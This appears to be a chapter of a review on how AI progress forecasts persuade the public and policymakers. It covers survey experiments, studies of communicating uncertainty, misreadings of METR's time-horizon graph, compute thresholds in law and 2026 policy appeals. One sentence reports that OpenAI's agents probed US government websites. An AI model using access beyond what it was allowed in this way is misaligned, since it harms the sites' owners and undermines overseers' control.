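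In the Swedish survey, people who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly expected uncontrollable superintelligence slightly later, with a correlation of 0.14. This does not show that learning about AI makes people less alarmed, because respondents judged their own knowledge, and people who already found AI less frightening may have been more willing to read about it. Fors Connolly and colleagues also calculated 24 correlations between personal characteristics and expected dates, so about one would look statistically significant by chance.

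Repeating a survey doesn't necessarily show why opinions changed. Between Quinnipiac's polls of April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who used AI for research rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who thought AI did more harm than good in daily life rose from 44% to 55%. Using AI may have made people like it less, or the new users may have liked it while everyone else read worrying news. Hatz and colleagues face the same problem in studying ChatGPT's effect on officials, and concede that they can't rule out other influences between 2022 and 2023.

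*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which follows the same people over time, may help to separate real changes of mind from noise. But the panel doesn't show why people changed their minds. The superforecasters who raised their estimates of AI's importance may have been reacting to METR's charts, to using new models themselves, or to what other forecasters were saying. To find out whether distrust of AI companies makes people doubt a forecast, researchers would have to show the same forecast to similar groups and change only the name of the forecaster.

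## Experiments that show people AI forecasts

One experiment comes close to testing whether people believe AI forecasts, though it varied the date instead of the forecaster. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, who had run the 2018 survey of Americans with Allan Dafoe, randomly divided 2,440 US adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" in 2026, 2030 or 2060. The text described AI that could take over jobs as different as nursing, teaching, legal clerking and software engineering. The control group read no date.

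Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own jobs and other people's, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about job loss and their support for several policies, including a universal basic income, retraining, limits on automation and more money for AI research.

### Earlier dates did not raise concern

Shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for retraining, basic income or limits on automation, according to the abstract reproduced in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast, those people were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group but wanted the same policies. These results don't support the assumption, often made by campaigners, that people will demand action once a threat feels close.

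UC Merced's press release, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), calls the increase in concern modest. Participants who read about rapid AI development expected automation somewhat sooner, but Menon and Zhang considered the change too small to be meaningful. One passage of the release says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which conflicts with the abstract and with a later passage saying that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss.

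Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have seemed more credible than an imminent date, but they did not measure how credible people found the forecasts. The result could also be due to chance. When three dates are each compared with the control group, the risk of at least one false positive on a single question is up to about 14%. A significant result for 2060 and a non-significant one for 2026 also don't show that the later date had a larger effect. The result would also be odd if people were thinking mainly of their own jobs, since a 40-year-old in 2024 will be 76 in 2060.

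The failure to detect an effect on policy views is evidence only against large effects. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. Comparing two groups of that size will usually detect a difference of eight percentage points in support for a policy that half the public favours, but will often miss a difference of three or four.

The participants also read only a date and a general reference to progress in machine learning and robotics, with no chart of time horizons and no doubling time. The experiment therefore tested whether people adopt a date because experts give it. Someone who is not persuaded by "experts predict 2030" might still be persuaded by the trend behind the prediction, or might find the trend even less convincing than the experts.

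### Do warnings about the future distract from present harms?

Some critics think that believing forecasts of very powerful AI is harmful because it draws attention away from the harms AI already causes. In 2023 the editors of Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (cited in *Big bang, low bar*). *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

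Hoes and Gilardi had one group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone. Afterwards, participants rated AI's ability to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

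The table shows how much the existential headlines changed people's ratings. The first experiment had 3,000 participants, the second 3,000 and the third 4,800.

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not reported | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not reported | +0.12 |
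| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they adjusted their significance tests for the number of comparisons. Only three results in the table remain significant at the 5% level: both increases for existential harm, and the 0.18 increase for immediate harm. The headlines thus made people more concerned about existential harm from AI and, if anything, slightly more concerned about immediate harm.

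The drop of 0.42 in the last row is the best evidence for distraction, but it narrowly missed significance after the adjustment (p = 0.051) and did not recur in the larger third experiment. The p-value reported for that experiment implies a 95% interval from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a real drop of 0.42 among its participants is unlikely. Participants in every group also considered AI more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it.

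A rating scale can't settle the whole dispute. A participant can rate both dangers highly, but a parliamentary committee that spends time on extinction has less time for biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI systems as human, similarly treats the Zurich result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

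*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds little support for the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from immediate AI problems, because attention to those problems had not fallen and had sometimes grown alongside such talk. But attention might have grown even more without it, and nobody can test this because we can't observe how the same legislature would have acted if it had never heard about existential risk.

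The Zurich experiments varied the kind of danger, but not its timing or the method used to predict it. They show that a few short texts can change what people believe AI could do, at least for the few minutes before they answer. Part of the change may come simply from reading about AI, since the control group read nothing.

### Ranges and vague caveats

An honest forecast of AI progress has a wide range of possible outcomes, and forecasters may worry that people will trust them less if they admit this. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) ran four online experiments with 4,249 people in Britain to test whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust, and reported them in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*.

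In the first experiment, some participants read that an official report had put British unemployment at 1,484,000. Others read the same number with a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". A third group read that there was some uncertainty and that the number could be somewhat higher or lower. Other groups read similar texts about tigers in India or global warming. Trust in the number averaged 4.52 out of 7 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague caveat.

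Pooling all four experiments gives the effects below, in standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| How the text stated uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Central number with a range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Vague verbal caveat | −0.55 | −0.21 |

In the third experiment, trust in the number fell when the range replaced the central number or was written as "±99,000", but not when an ordinary range followed the central number. The word "estimated" did not reduce trust, but it also did not make participants consider the number less certain. Ajeya Cotra's forecast of time horizons gives a median with a range around it, which is close to the format that did best.

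The width of the range had surprisingly little effect. One range in the third experiment put the fall in unemployment between 17,000 and 215,000, a factor of almost 13, but it did not significantly lower trust when shown with the central number. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, is about as wide in proportion. The unemployment result is good news for forecasters who fear that wide ranges look incompetent, but it may also mean that readers can't tell a wide range from a narrow one without help. In the second experiment, making the range four times as wide did not significantly change how uncertain people thought the number was.

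Van der Bles and colleagues also tested a real news story on the BBC website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an unemployment rate of 3.9%. Adding the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%" did not affect trust in the figure or in the statisticians. These readers had chosen to click on a survey link, and about three-quarters were men.

All of these numbers described the past or present. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) ran the closest test with forecasts, in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. In May 2020 they gave 2,309 British adults an estimate of average daily coronavirus deaths for either the past week or the week ahead. The forecast was 591 deaths a day, with a range from 371 to 1,081. Giving a range did not lower trust in the number for either week, while a vague caveat lowered it by 0.25 standard deviations. Neither changed trust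 in the source.

Their larger experiment, with 10,519 people in 12 countries, did find that giving a range slightly lowered trust in a hospitalisation rate, by 0.15 points out of 7. Kerr and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which a range around forecast coronavirus deaths reduced people's general trust in scientists. But *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source. Of those studies, 23 showed no effect individually.

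A forecast of next week's death toll differs from a forecast of AI in 2030 in ways that could matter. Epidemiologists can calculate a range for the death toll from a model, and people will soon know whether the toll fell within it. Most of the uncertainty about AI in 2030 is about whether the trend will continue at all, and no formula gives a reliable range for that. *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* notes that researchers know little about how people respond to this deeper, more subjective uncertainty.

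AI forecasters also disagree with one another, as when one predicts 2028 and another 2050. Such disagreement may reduce trust more than admitting gaps in knowledge does. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 43 articles. It found that admitting gaps in knowledge had a tiny positive effect on credibility (0.09 standard deviations), while disagreement among experts had a tiny negative effect (−0.12).

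Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, propose that stated uncertainty may lower trust more among people who already agree with the evidence. If so, hedging a forecast of rapid AI progress would reduce trust more among people who already expect such progress than among sceptics. Van der Bles and colleagues found no such pattern when they tested immigration figures. People hostile to immigration trusted the figures less, but adding a range or caveat affected them no differently from anyone else.

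### Crying wolf

A forecaster who warns early risks a false alarm, and people who have heard several false alarms may ignore the next warning. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) studied this with a game about icy roads in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*. The study had 354 participants and found that false alarms had a moderate effect, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. LeClerc's 2014 dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, contains detailed results for what appears to be the same experiment.

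Students at the University of Washington decided on each of 60 winter nights whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of frost was at least 1,000/5,000, or 20%. Most of the students got advice from a computer program, whose threshold for recommending salt differed between groups. Half of the advised students also saw the probability of frost.

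Frost came on 18 of the 60 nights. LeClerc's figures imply the error counts below. Trust in the forecasts was rated from 1 to 6.

| Program advises salt from | False alarms | Missed frosts | Trust, advice only | Trust, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of frost | 38 | 0 | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| 20% | 29 | 2 | 2.42 | 2.83 |
| 30% | 18 | 6 | 2.69 | 2.77 |
| 40% | 8 | 11 | 2.57 | 2.94 |

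Even the best possible advice, in the 20% row, was wrong about two-thirds of the times it recommended salt. Salt is cheap compared with an accident, so it is worth using even on nights when it will probably be unnecessary. A government that prepares for rapid AI progress could be in the same position. If preparing costs a tenth of the damage it would prevent, it is worthwhile whenever the probability of rapid progress is above 10%, and most such preparations would turn out to be unnecessary.

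As false alarms became rarer, trust rose by 0.46 standard deviations between the top and bottom rows, averaged across both formats. The students with the 40% program gave the highest average trust ratings, but their choices matched its advice no more often than the choices of students who received no advice.

Warning less often, by moving from the 20% program to the 30% one, had no significant effect on trust, obedience or the quality of decisions among students who saw only advice. But showing the probability alongside the 20% program's advice cut the average expected cost per night from $1,050 to $991, an improvement of about 0.9 standard deviations, and made students more likely to follow the advice. Their trust rose by about 0.4 standard deviations, though that increase was not quite significant (p = 0.09).

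Showing people probabilities can also lead them to make worse decisions. In an earlier version of the game, students who saw a chance of frost between 17% and 23% salted less often than students who saw only a temperature, although salting was the better choice. Officials may likewise dismiss a forecast that gives AI a 20% chance of automating most office work by 2028, even if that chance would justify preparing.

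Students in the game could see that the forecasts were reliable. The stated probabilities averaged 29%, which implies about 17 frosts in 60 nights, and 18 came. Transformative AI can arrive only once, so nobody can check a 20% probability by waiting for it. How long people must wait also depends on the forecast year. By November 2026, someone who had read Menon and Zhang's 2026 forecast could reasonably treat it as a false alarm, while someone who had read the 2060 forecast would have another 34 years to wait.

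In the meantime, the public will judge AI forecasters by their shorter-term predictions, including the misses that newspapers report. The evidence on whether people forgive such misses is mixed. In one of LeClerc's experiments, students who received inaccurate forecasts first did not regain their trust when the forecasts improved. But LeClerc also cites hurricane research which found that most people who evacuate unnecessarily would evacuate again. He cites further evidence that people who understand what caused a false alarm are more likely to tolerate it, which gives forecasters a reason to explain their misses in public.

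Economists at Oxford have registered a more direct test, a trial of whether stating uncertainty protects a forecaster's credibility when the data turn out differently from the forecast (Mcmahon 2025, *Understanding Uncertainty*). The trial would combine the two problems in one experiment, which neither the studies of ranges nor the road-salting game did for a single public forecast.

### Why the coronavirus message changed opinions

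In March 2020, correcting Americans' beliefs about how fast coronavirus cases were growing raised their support for social distancing. Four years later, Menon and Zhang found that showing people a forecast of early transformative AI did not change their support for policies. The contrast may be smaller than it looks, because the coronavirus effects were barely statistically significant and Menon and Zhang could have missed a small effect. But there are also good reasons to expect the results to differ.

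The coronavirus experiments changed people's estimates of the epidemic, so they could reveal any link between those estimates and policy views. The AI message seems to have failed at an earlier step, because Menon and Zhang's forecasts hardly changed people's estimates of when automation would happen. Their experiment therefore can't show what Americans would want if they really believed that AI was about to replace teachers and software engineers.

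Trust in the source could explain why beliefs changed in one case but not the other. Participants in the coronavirus experiments could compare what they read with case numbers in the daily news, and some only had to calculate the effects of a growth rate they had already accepted. Menon and Zhang asked people to trust experts about a disputed future, when many Americans distrusted the companies building AI. The 2060 result fits this explanation only if credibility was the reason for it.

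Visible harm probably mattered too. People were falling ill and dying in March 2020, while few participants in March 2024 would have known a nurse or teacher whom AI had replaced. But visible harm can't be necessary for changing beliefs, because the Zurich headlines made people take AI catastrophes more seriously even though none had happened. It may matter more for policy, where people have to give something up now.

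The remedies differ even more. Keeping people apart directly slows an epidemic, and faster growth is a reason to start immediately. There is no equally obvious policy for AI and jobs. A person can favour retraining whether they expect automation in 2030 or 2060, and someone who expects it within two years may think retraining is pointless because AI would take the new job too. If an early date raises some people's support for retraining and lowers others', average support can stay the same even if the forecast changed many minds.

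The AI experiment is the harder test because of the outcomes it measured. Social distancing was new and supposedly temporary, and few people had fixed opinions about it. Americans had argued about basic income for years before they read Menon and Zhang's text, and a paragraph about AI is unlikely to overturn a view based on beliefs about taxes, work and the role of government. Menon and Zhang connect their result to a larger body of research in which making a risk feel closer often fails to increase support for policies against it.

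## How researchers have presented trends to policymakers and the press

Menon and Zhang controlled what their participants read, but officials and journalists usually learn of a trend after several other people have summarised it, and any of them may have left out a condition. METR's time-horizon graph is the best-documented case, because we can compare the written versions through which it passed from the technical paper to investors.

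### METR's graph, from the paper to investors

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of Kwa and colleagues' paper, forecasts when AI systems will complete month-long software tasks (167 working hours) with a 50% success rate. The researchers gave an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031, assuming that the trend continues and carries over to real work. They warned that most of their uncertainty was about whether those two assumptions hold, and that the interval does not include this uncertainty.

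The second condition is hard to meet. The researchers scored their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as scarce resources or the need to coordinate with others in real time. The tasks averaged 3.2, and none scored above 8. The researchers thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

METR's blog post of the same title (2025) kept several of the paper's warnings. It stated that the best agents could not yet carry out substantive projects by themselves, and that the link between test results and real-world impact was unclear. But it concluded that AI systems would be able to carry out month-long projects if the trend continued to the end of the decade. This conclusion leaves out the 50% success rate, the restriction to software and the second condition.

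The timeframe in the post's summary differs between copies. The Substack version predicts that agents will do a large share of software tasks that take people days or weeks "in under five years", while a forum copy, *METR: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (West, 2025), has "in under a decade". Five years fits the paper's central estimate of late 2029 for month-long tasks, but the paper's interval extends almost a year beyond the five-year mark.

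Within weeks, Marcus and Davis complained in *The latest AI scaling graph* that METR's blog and tweets had dropped the caveats in the technical paper, which they considered mostly responsible work. They were right about the missing condition but overstated the case against the blog post, which also warns of "substantial model error".

The better examples of people applying a graph about software to other kinds of thinking came from social media. In one post, the writer predicted that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest cognitive tasks that take over an hour. None of the tweets examined mentioned that the graph might not apply beyond software. The tweets weren't collected systematically, so we can't tell how common the mistake was.

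News reports often put the simplified claim first and the caveats later. A February 2026 Sky News report, carried by Coast FM as *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), said near the top that AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. Further down, it explained the 50% success rate and noted that a business relying on that rate wouldn't last very long. It also quoted METR's Joel Becker as saying his team was increasingly nervous about its measurements.

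An April 2026 New York Times article, reprinted in The Star as *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), explained that METR's chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI can replace or how likely an AI takeover is. But the version in The Indian Express also says the doubling applies to tasks that agents complete "reliably", even though the chart uses a 50% success rate. In November, Newsroom America wrongly reported that METR's original plot showed a doubling every four months, when the original figure was seven months.

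Investors extrapolated the trend furthest. In January 2026 the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital published *2026: This is AGI*, which projects that agents will "work reliably" on tasks that take human experts a day by 2028, a year by 2034 and a century by 2037. The projection starts from about 30 minutes of reliable work. Claude Opus 4.5 could already complete tasks that take humans nearly five hours with 50% success, so Sequoia probably used a stricter standard, such as 80%.

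Sequoia's arithmetic is roughly right. A century of work is about 200,000 hours, or 400,000 times half an hour. Going from half an hour to a century takes 18.6 doublings, or just under 11 years at seven months each. But METR's data covered less than seven years, and few of its tasks took people longer than a day. Sequoia's partners admitted that agents still fail and described themselves as "blissfully unencumbered by the details". They gave no range for their dates.

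### METR's corrections

Kwa tried to correct such readings the same month, in a note for METR (2026). He called it "fraught" to speculate about horizons of months or years, since METR's tasks are self-contained and most projects of that length require collaboration. If an AI system had a three-year horizon, it would be unclear whether the system could do a three-year project alone or only with regular feedback from a manager. METR has no tasks that could test this.

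Kwa admitted he had no idea whether Claude Opus 4.5's true time horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. For tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen, METR had found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. A doubled horizon doesn't double how much work a company can automate, because the failures that remain may take people longer to fix. He still stood by the slope of the long-run trend and the extrapolated date of 2030 for month-long tasks.

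In February, MIT Technology Review called METR's chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI". Thompson (2026) recounts in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood* that Sydney Von Arx of METR told the magazine people were reading too much into the chart in several ways. Thompson argues that a measure loses precision when it becomes a meme. His article, published on 17 March, repeats METR's February estimate of more than 14 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, although METR had corrected its calculations two weeks earlier, lowering the figure to about 12 hours.

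Some writers mention the main caveat and then set it aside. In a popular explainer, Todd explains well why AI hasn't automated most office work: real jobs are ill-defined, depend on context and involve other people. He then writes that METR's time-horizon graph suggests this is about to change. But METR's tasks are well defined and need little context, so longer horizons on them don't show that AI systems are learning to do ill-defined work.

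METR's staff have also made the message harder to follow. One METR researcher told old college friends, in a note he later posted online, that he felt "very confident" the future would be "totally insane and chaotic". Becker told Sky News that he had stopped paying into a pension. When the New York Times asked METR's researchers how likely it was that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build ever better successors, would start in 2026, their answers ranged from below 1% to around 10%. Someone can consistently distrust the exact numbers and still be alarmed by the trend, but a reporter with space for only one quotation will probably choose Becker's remark about his pension.

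METR has since made some caveats harder to miss. Its results page now has the warning about measurements above 16 hours on the graph itself, along with a list of questions and answers about common misreadings. Kinniment and colleagues state in the title of METR's November update that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots with the horizons, which would let readers see how well the model fits the tasks. Nobody has tested whether any of these measures reduces misreading.

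### Did the graph persuade anyone?

METR's graph reached many people. *AI 2027*, which used METR's trend in its forecast, had an audience of millions that included the Vice President of the United States, according to *The “Length” of “Horizons”*. In The Indian Express, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford calls METR's evaluations "hugely influential", and the reporter suggests, without offering evidence, that it may be only a slight exaggeration to say the chart is holding up the global stock market. Investors could also see AI companies' revenue, and some may have cited the graph to justify purchases they had already decided on.

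Witkin thinks the graph shows how easily even experts agree with flawed research when it gives a widely accepted story "a sheen of rigor". That may be true of some experts, but others had better reasons to agree, because new models kept landing on or above the line. Separating the two groups would have required asking experts for their forecasts before and after they saw the graph.

A forecast's reach is a poor measure of its persuasiveness, because a policymaker can take it seriously and still reject the policy that many of its readers draw from it. In a May 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times, Vice President JD Vance said that he had read *AI 2027*. When asked about slowing down, he worried that China would continue if the United States paused.

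### Compute forecasts and legal thresholds

Forecasts of training compute reached officials more directly. Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024) for policymakers. He had worked on weapons policy at the Pentagon. Most of his data came from Epoch AI, and several of its researchers commented on his drafts.

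Scharre projected that by the late 2020s or early 2030s, companies could train models with about 1,000 times as much compute as GPT-4. At the seven-month doubling time he used, a thousandfold increase takes just under six years. He also estimated that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance every eight to nine months. That adds another factor of 1,000 in about seven years, so "effective compute" could reach a million times GPT-4's.

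His caveats were prominent. He called the growth unsustainable, and in his cost projection he assumed that it would slow as spending approached what private companies can afford. According to the caption beside the projection's chart, the rate of slowing is arbitrary. The chart also shows a 95% confidence interval, but an official cannot use such an interval to judge how likely an arbitrary assumption is to be wrong.

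Scharre's compute projection has held up well so far. Doubling every seven months from GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP gives about 1.3 × 10²⁷ for September 2026, and the outside estimate for GPT-6 Astra is almost 10²⁷. That estimate is uncertain and covers only one model, but it fits Scharre's rate better than the faster growth rate of four to five times a year.

He was less cautious in his recommendations. CNAS's summary states that waiting for concrete harms will "almost certainly" make regulation too late. A compute projection alone can't establish that, because whether regulation comes too late also depends on which harms occur, how much warning they give and how fast a legislature could react.

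Governments had begun to set regulatory thresholds based on training compute before his report. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The following month, xAI released Grok 3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates was trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. California adopted the 10²⁶ threshold in SB 53 in September 2025.

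How long a compute threshold remains useful depends on how many models exceed it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that number under three scenarios. It included only notable models, such as those with record scores or many citations, and counted each large training run once, even if the developer later made several versions from it.

| Scenario | Hardware cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 |
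|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | about 80 | 528 |

In the median scenario, the number of models roughly doubles every year. An agency that could examine 30 models closely would need nearly eight times the staff or a much quicker procedure three years later.

The conservative scenario is the most useful for a sceptical official. It assumes that AI disappoints and that investment levels off once companies have finished the clusters already under construction. The number of models above the fixed threshold still rises sixfold in three years, because cheaper chips allow more training runs to cross it. An official can therefore doubt that AI progress will stay fast and still accept that the threshold will cover more and more models.

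Epoch AI's projections also involved judgement. Its researchers lowered the investment figures in two scenarios after finding that they implied an unreasonable demand for electricity in 2030, and they compared their assumptions with forecasts from 13 colleagues. It will be hard to check the projection in early 2027, because leading developers no longer publish their training compute, and an estimate of 8 × 10²⁵ that may be wrong by a factor of three doesn't show whether a model is above or below the threshold.

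Regulators could raise the threshold as the largest runs grow. In the median scenario, training compute grows 4.6-fold a year, so a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP at the start of 2025 would have to reach about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the start of 2030 to keep pace. Only about 11 new models that year would have at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run, a manageable number.

However, as algorithms improve, a rising threshold would miss capabilities that once worried regulators. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight and a half months, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today could be matched in three years with about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below even the European threshold. Any dangerous capability will be just as dangerous in the cheaper model, and many more developers will be able to afford it.

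California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a related objection when he vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, arguing that rules aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security because smaller models might be as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10²⁶ figure but requires a state agency to review the law's definitions every year. The European Commission can also change its threshold. These provisions let officials respond to the trend without relying on a particular forecast.

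### The International AI Safety Report and the evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is meant to show governments where experts agree and disagree. Britain commissioned it after hosting the first AI safety summit in 2023. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated members of its advisory panel.

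The interim edition of May 2024 said that if recent trends continued, developers would train some models by the end of 2026 with 40 to 100 times the compute of the largest models published in 2023, and would use that compute 3 to 20 times more efficiently. Multiplying the two ranges gives 120 to 2,000 times the effective compute.

GPT-6 Astra's estimated compute is about 48 times GPT-4's, which is within the forecast range. But it is only about 20 times Gemini Ultra's, which Epoch AI estimates at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023 and released it two months later. The forecast was too high if Gemini Ultra counts as a 2023 model, and right if it doesn't.

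The first full edition, published in January 2025, was more cautious about what the models would do. Bengio and his colleagues wrote that capabilities could advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, and that experts disagreed about which to expect. This was an honest account of the disagreement, but no later result could contradict it. The February 2026 edition gave officials more to watch for, saying that progress might slow if data or energy ran short, or accelerate if AI systems sped up AI research.

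The report is best known for describing an "evidence dilemma" that governments face. If they act early, on weak evidence, they may impose measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may be too late to prevent the harm.

A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose precautions cost 10, the harm they would prevent costs 100, and officials think there is a 20% chance of dangerously fast progress. Acting now costs 10. Officials who wait for conclusive evidence pay nothing if progress is slow. If it is fast, they pay 10 if the evidence comes in time and 100 if it comes too late. If q is the chance that it comes too late, the expected cost of waiting is

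0.2 × (10 × (1 − q) + 100 × q) = 2 + 18q

Waiting is better as long as q is below 44%. Scharre's "almost certainly" implies a q close to 1, so acting early is clearly better. Someone who expects years of visible warning signs would put q much lower and could reasonably wait, even if they agreed with Scharre about the 20%. Doubling times matter mainly because faster progress leaves less time between a clear warning and the harm.

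Governments also have options besides acting fully and waiting. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that evidence is often scarce because nobody has required companies to produce it, and recommends rules that would make developers disclose more. Such rules cost less than restrictions on development, and in the calculation above they would lower q.

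The report's influence on policy is hard to identify. It gave careful ranges and had the backing of many governments, but it did not keep American support. TIME reported in February 2026 that the United States had declined to back the second edition.

### GPT-5 and the appeals of 2026

Officials have also used AI results to argue against early dates for AGI. Within days of GPT-5's release in August 2025, David Sacks posted that "doomer" predictions of a rapid takeoff had been wrong, because the leading models had similar scores and no company was pulling away. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the idea of imminent AGI had been harmful and was now effectively disproved.

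GPT-5 was slightly ahead of METR's long-run trend, in which time horizons double every seven months. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes in February, that trend gives about 100 minutes for August, and GPT-5 reached about 137. The result counted against the fastest forecasts, such as the eight-hour horizon by August that Greenblatt had considered possible. Sacks's point about competition was separate, since time horizons can rise quickly whether one company leads or five are level.

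The appeals of September 2026 came largely from people inside the industry. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and seeking international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first of these proposals. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

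The same month, more than 20 researchers, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, published a joint paper. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, they wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggested AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. METR's original paper gave a later interval, starting in late 2028, for tasks of only one month. METR's graph lost qualifications like "tentative" as it spread.

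On 23 September, Altman and Amodei warned the UN Security Council that AI could be a risk to everyone, the Associated Press reported. In July 2023, Amodei had told a Senate subcommittee that a straightforward extrapolation of current systems suggested a substantial risk that AI would help many more people carry out large biological attacks within two to three years. That period has ended without a known attack of this kind, but Amodei was predicting what AI would make possible, and the absence of attacks doesn't show whether AI systems have that capability.

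President Trump rejected the call for new limits. Axios reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026) that he had dismissed other guardrails within days of Amodei's essay. On 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI and joined the heads of six technology companies in signing a voluntary, legally unenforceable accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Four days earlier, the United States had announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology.

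It is unclear whether the appeals led to the accord, although its outside auditors resemble Amodei's outside evaluators. Between the appeals and the accord, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites. Officials may have been reacting to that or to the companies' lobbying, or following earlier plans of their own. The clearest effect of the appeals is Altman's promise, though his company was already under pressure over safety.

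### What is known about each method of persuasion

Forecasters have used several methods to convince people, but hardly any have been tested with AI forecasts. The best evidence on how to present a single graph comes from the epidemic experiments, in which the choice of axis affected people's understanding more clearly than their policy views. Readers of METR's graph also have to understand an unfamiliar unit before they can read the slope.

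Several independent measures should be more convincing than a single graph, at least to a careful reader, though no experiment has compared the two formats. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* presents seven exhibits, including AI revenue, METR's graph and a mathematical breakthrough. Some are unfavourable, such as AI's poor results at running a business, and the article also gives reasons AGI could still be a long way off. The measures also have to be independent. CNAS's projections and Epoch AI's reports, for example, agree about compute mostly because they use the same data.

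The comparison with early 2020 appeals to people who remember how suddenly the pandemic arrived. A British entrepreneur described it to Sky News as "Nothing, nothing, nothing, everything". Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, made the same comparison at the start of his widely read essay *Something Big Is Happening* (2026). The experiments by Lammers and colleagues show that explaining exponential growth could raise support for social distancing during a real epidemic, but not that remembering the epidemic makes people believe a forecast about AI. A sceptic can also accept that the virus spread exponentially and deny that AI will improve exponentially.

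Scenarios such as *AI 2027* attract readers who would not read a table of doubling times, but readers can mistake a vivid story for a likely one. Participants in Menon and Zhang's experiment read dates without a story, so it did not test scenarios. Nobody seems to have measured whether reading *AI 2027* changes people's forecasts, or for how long.

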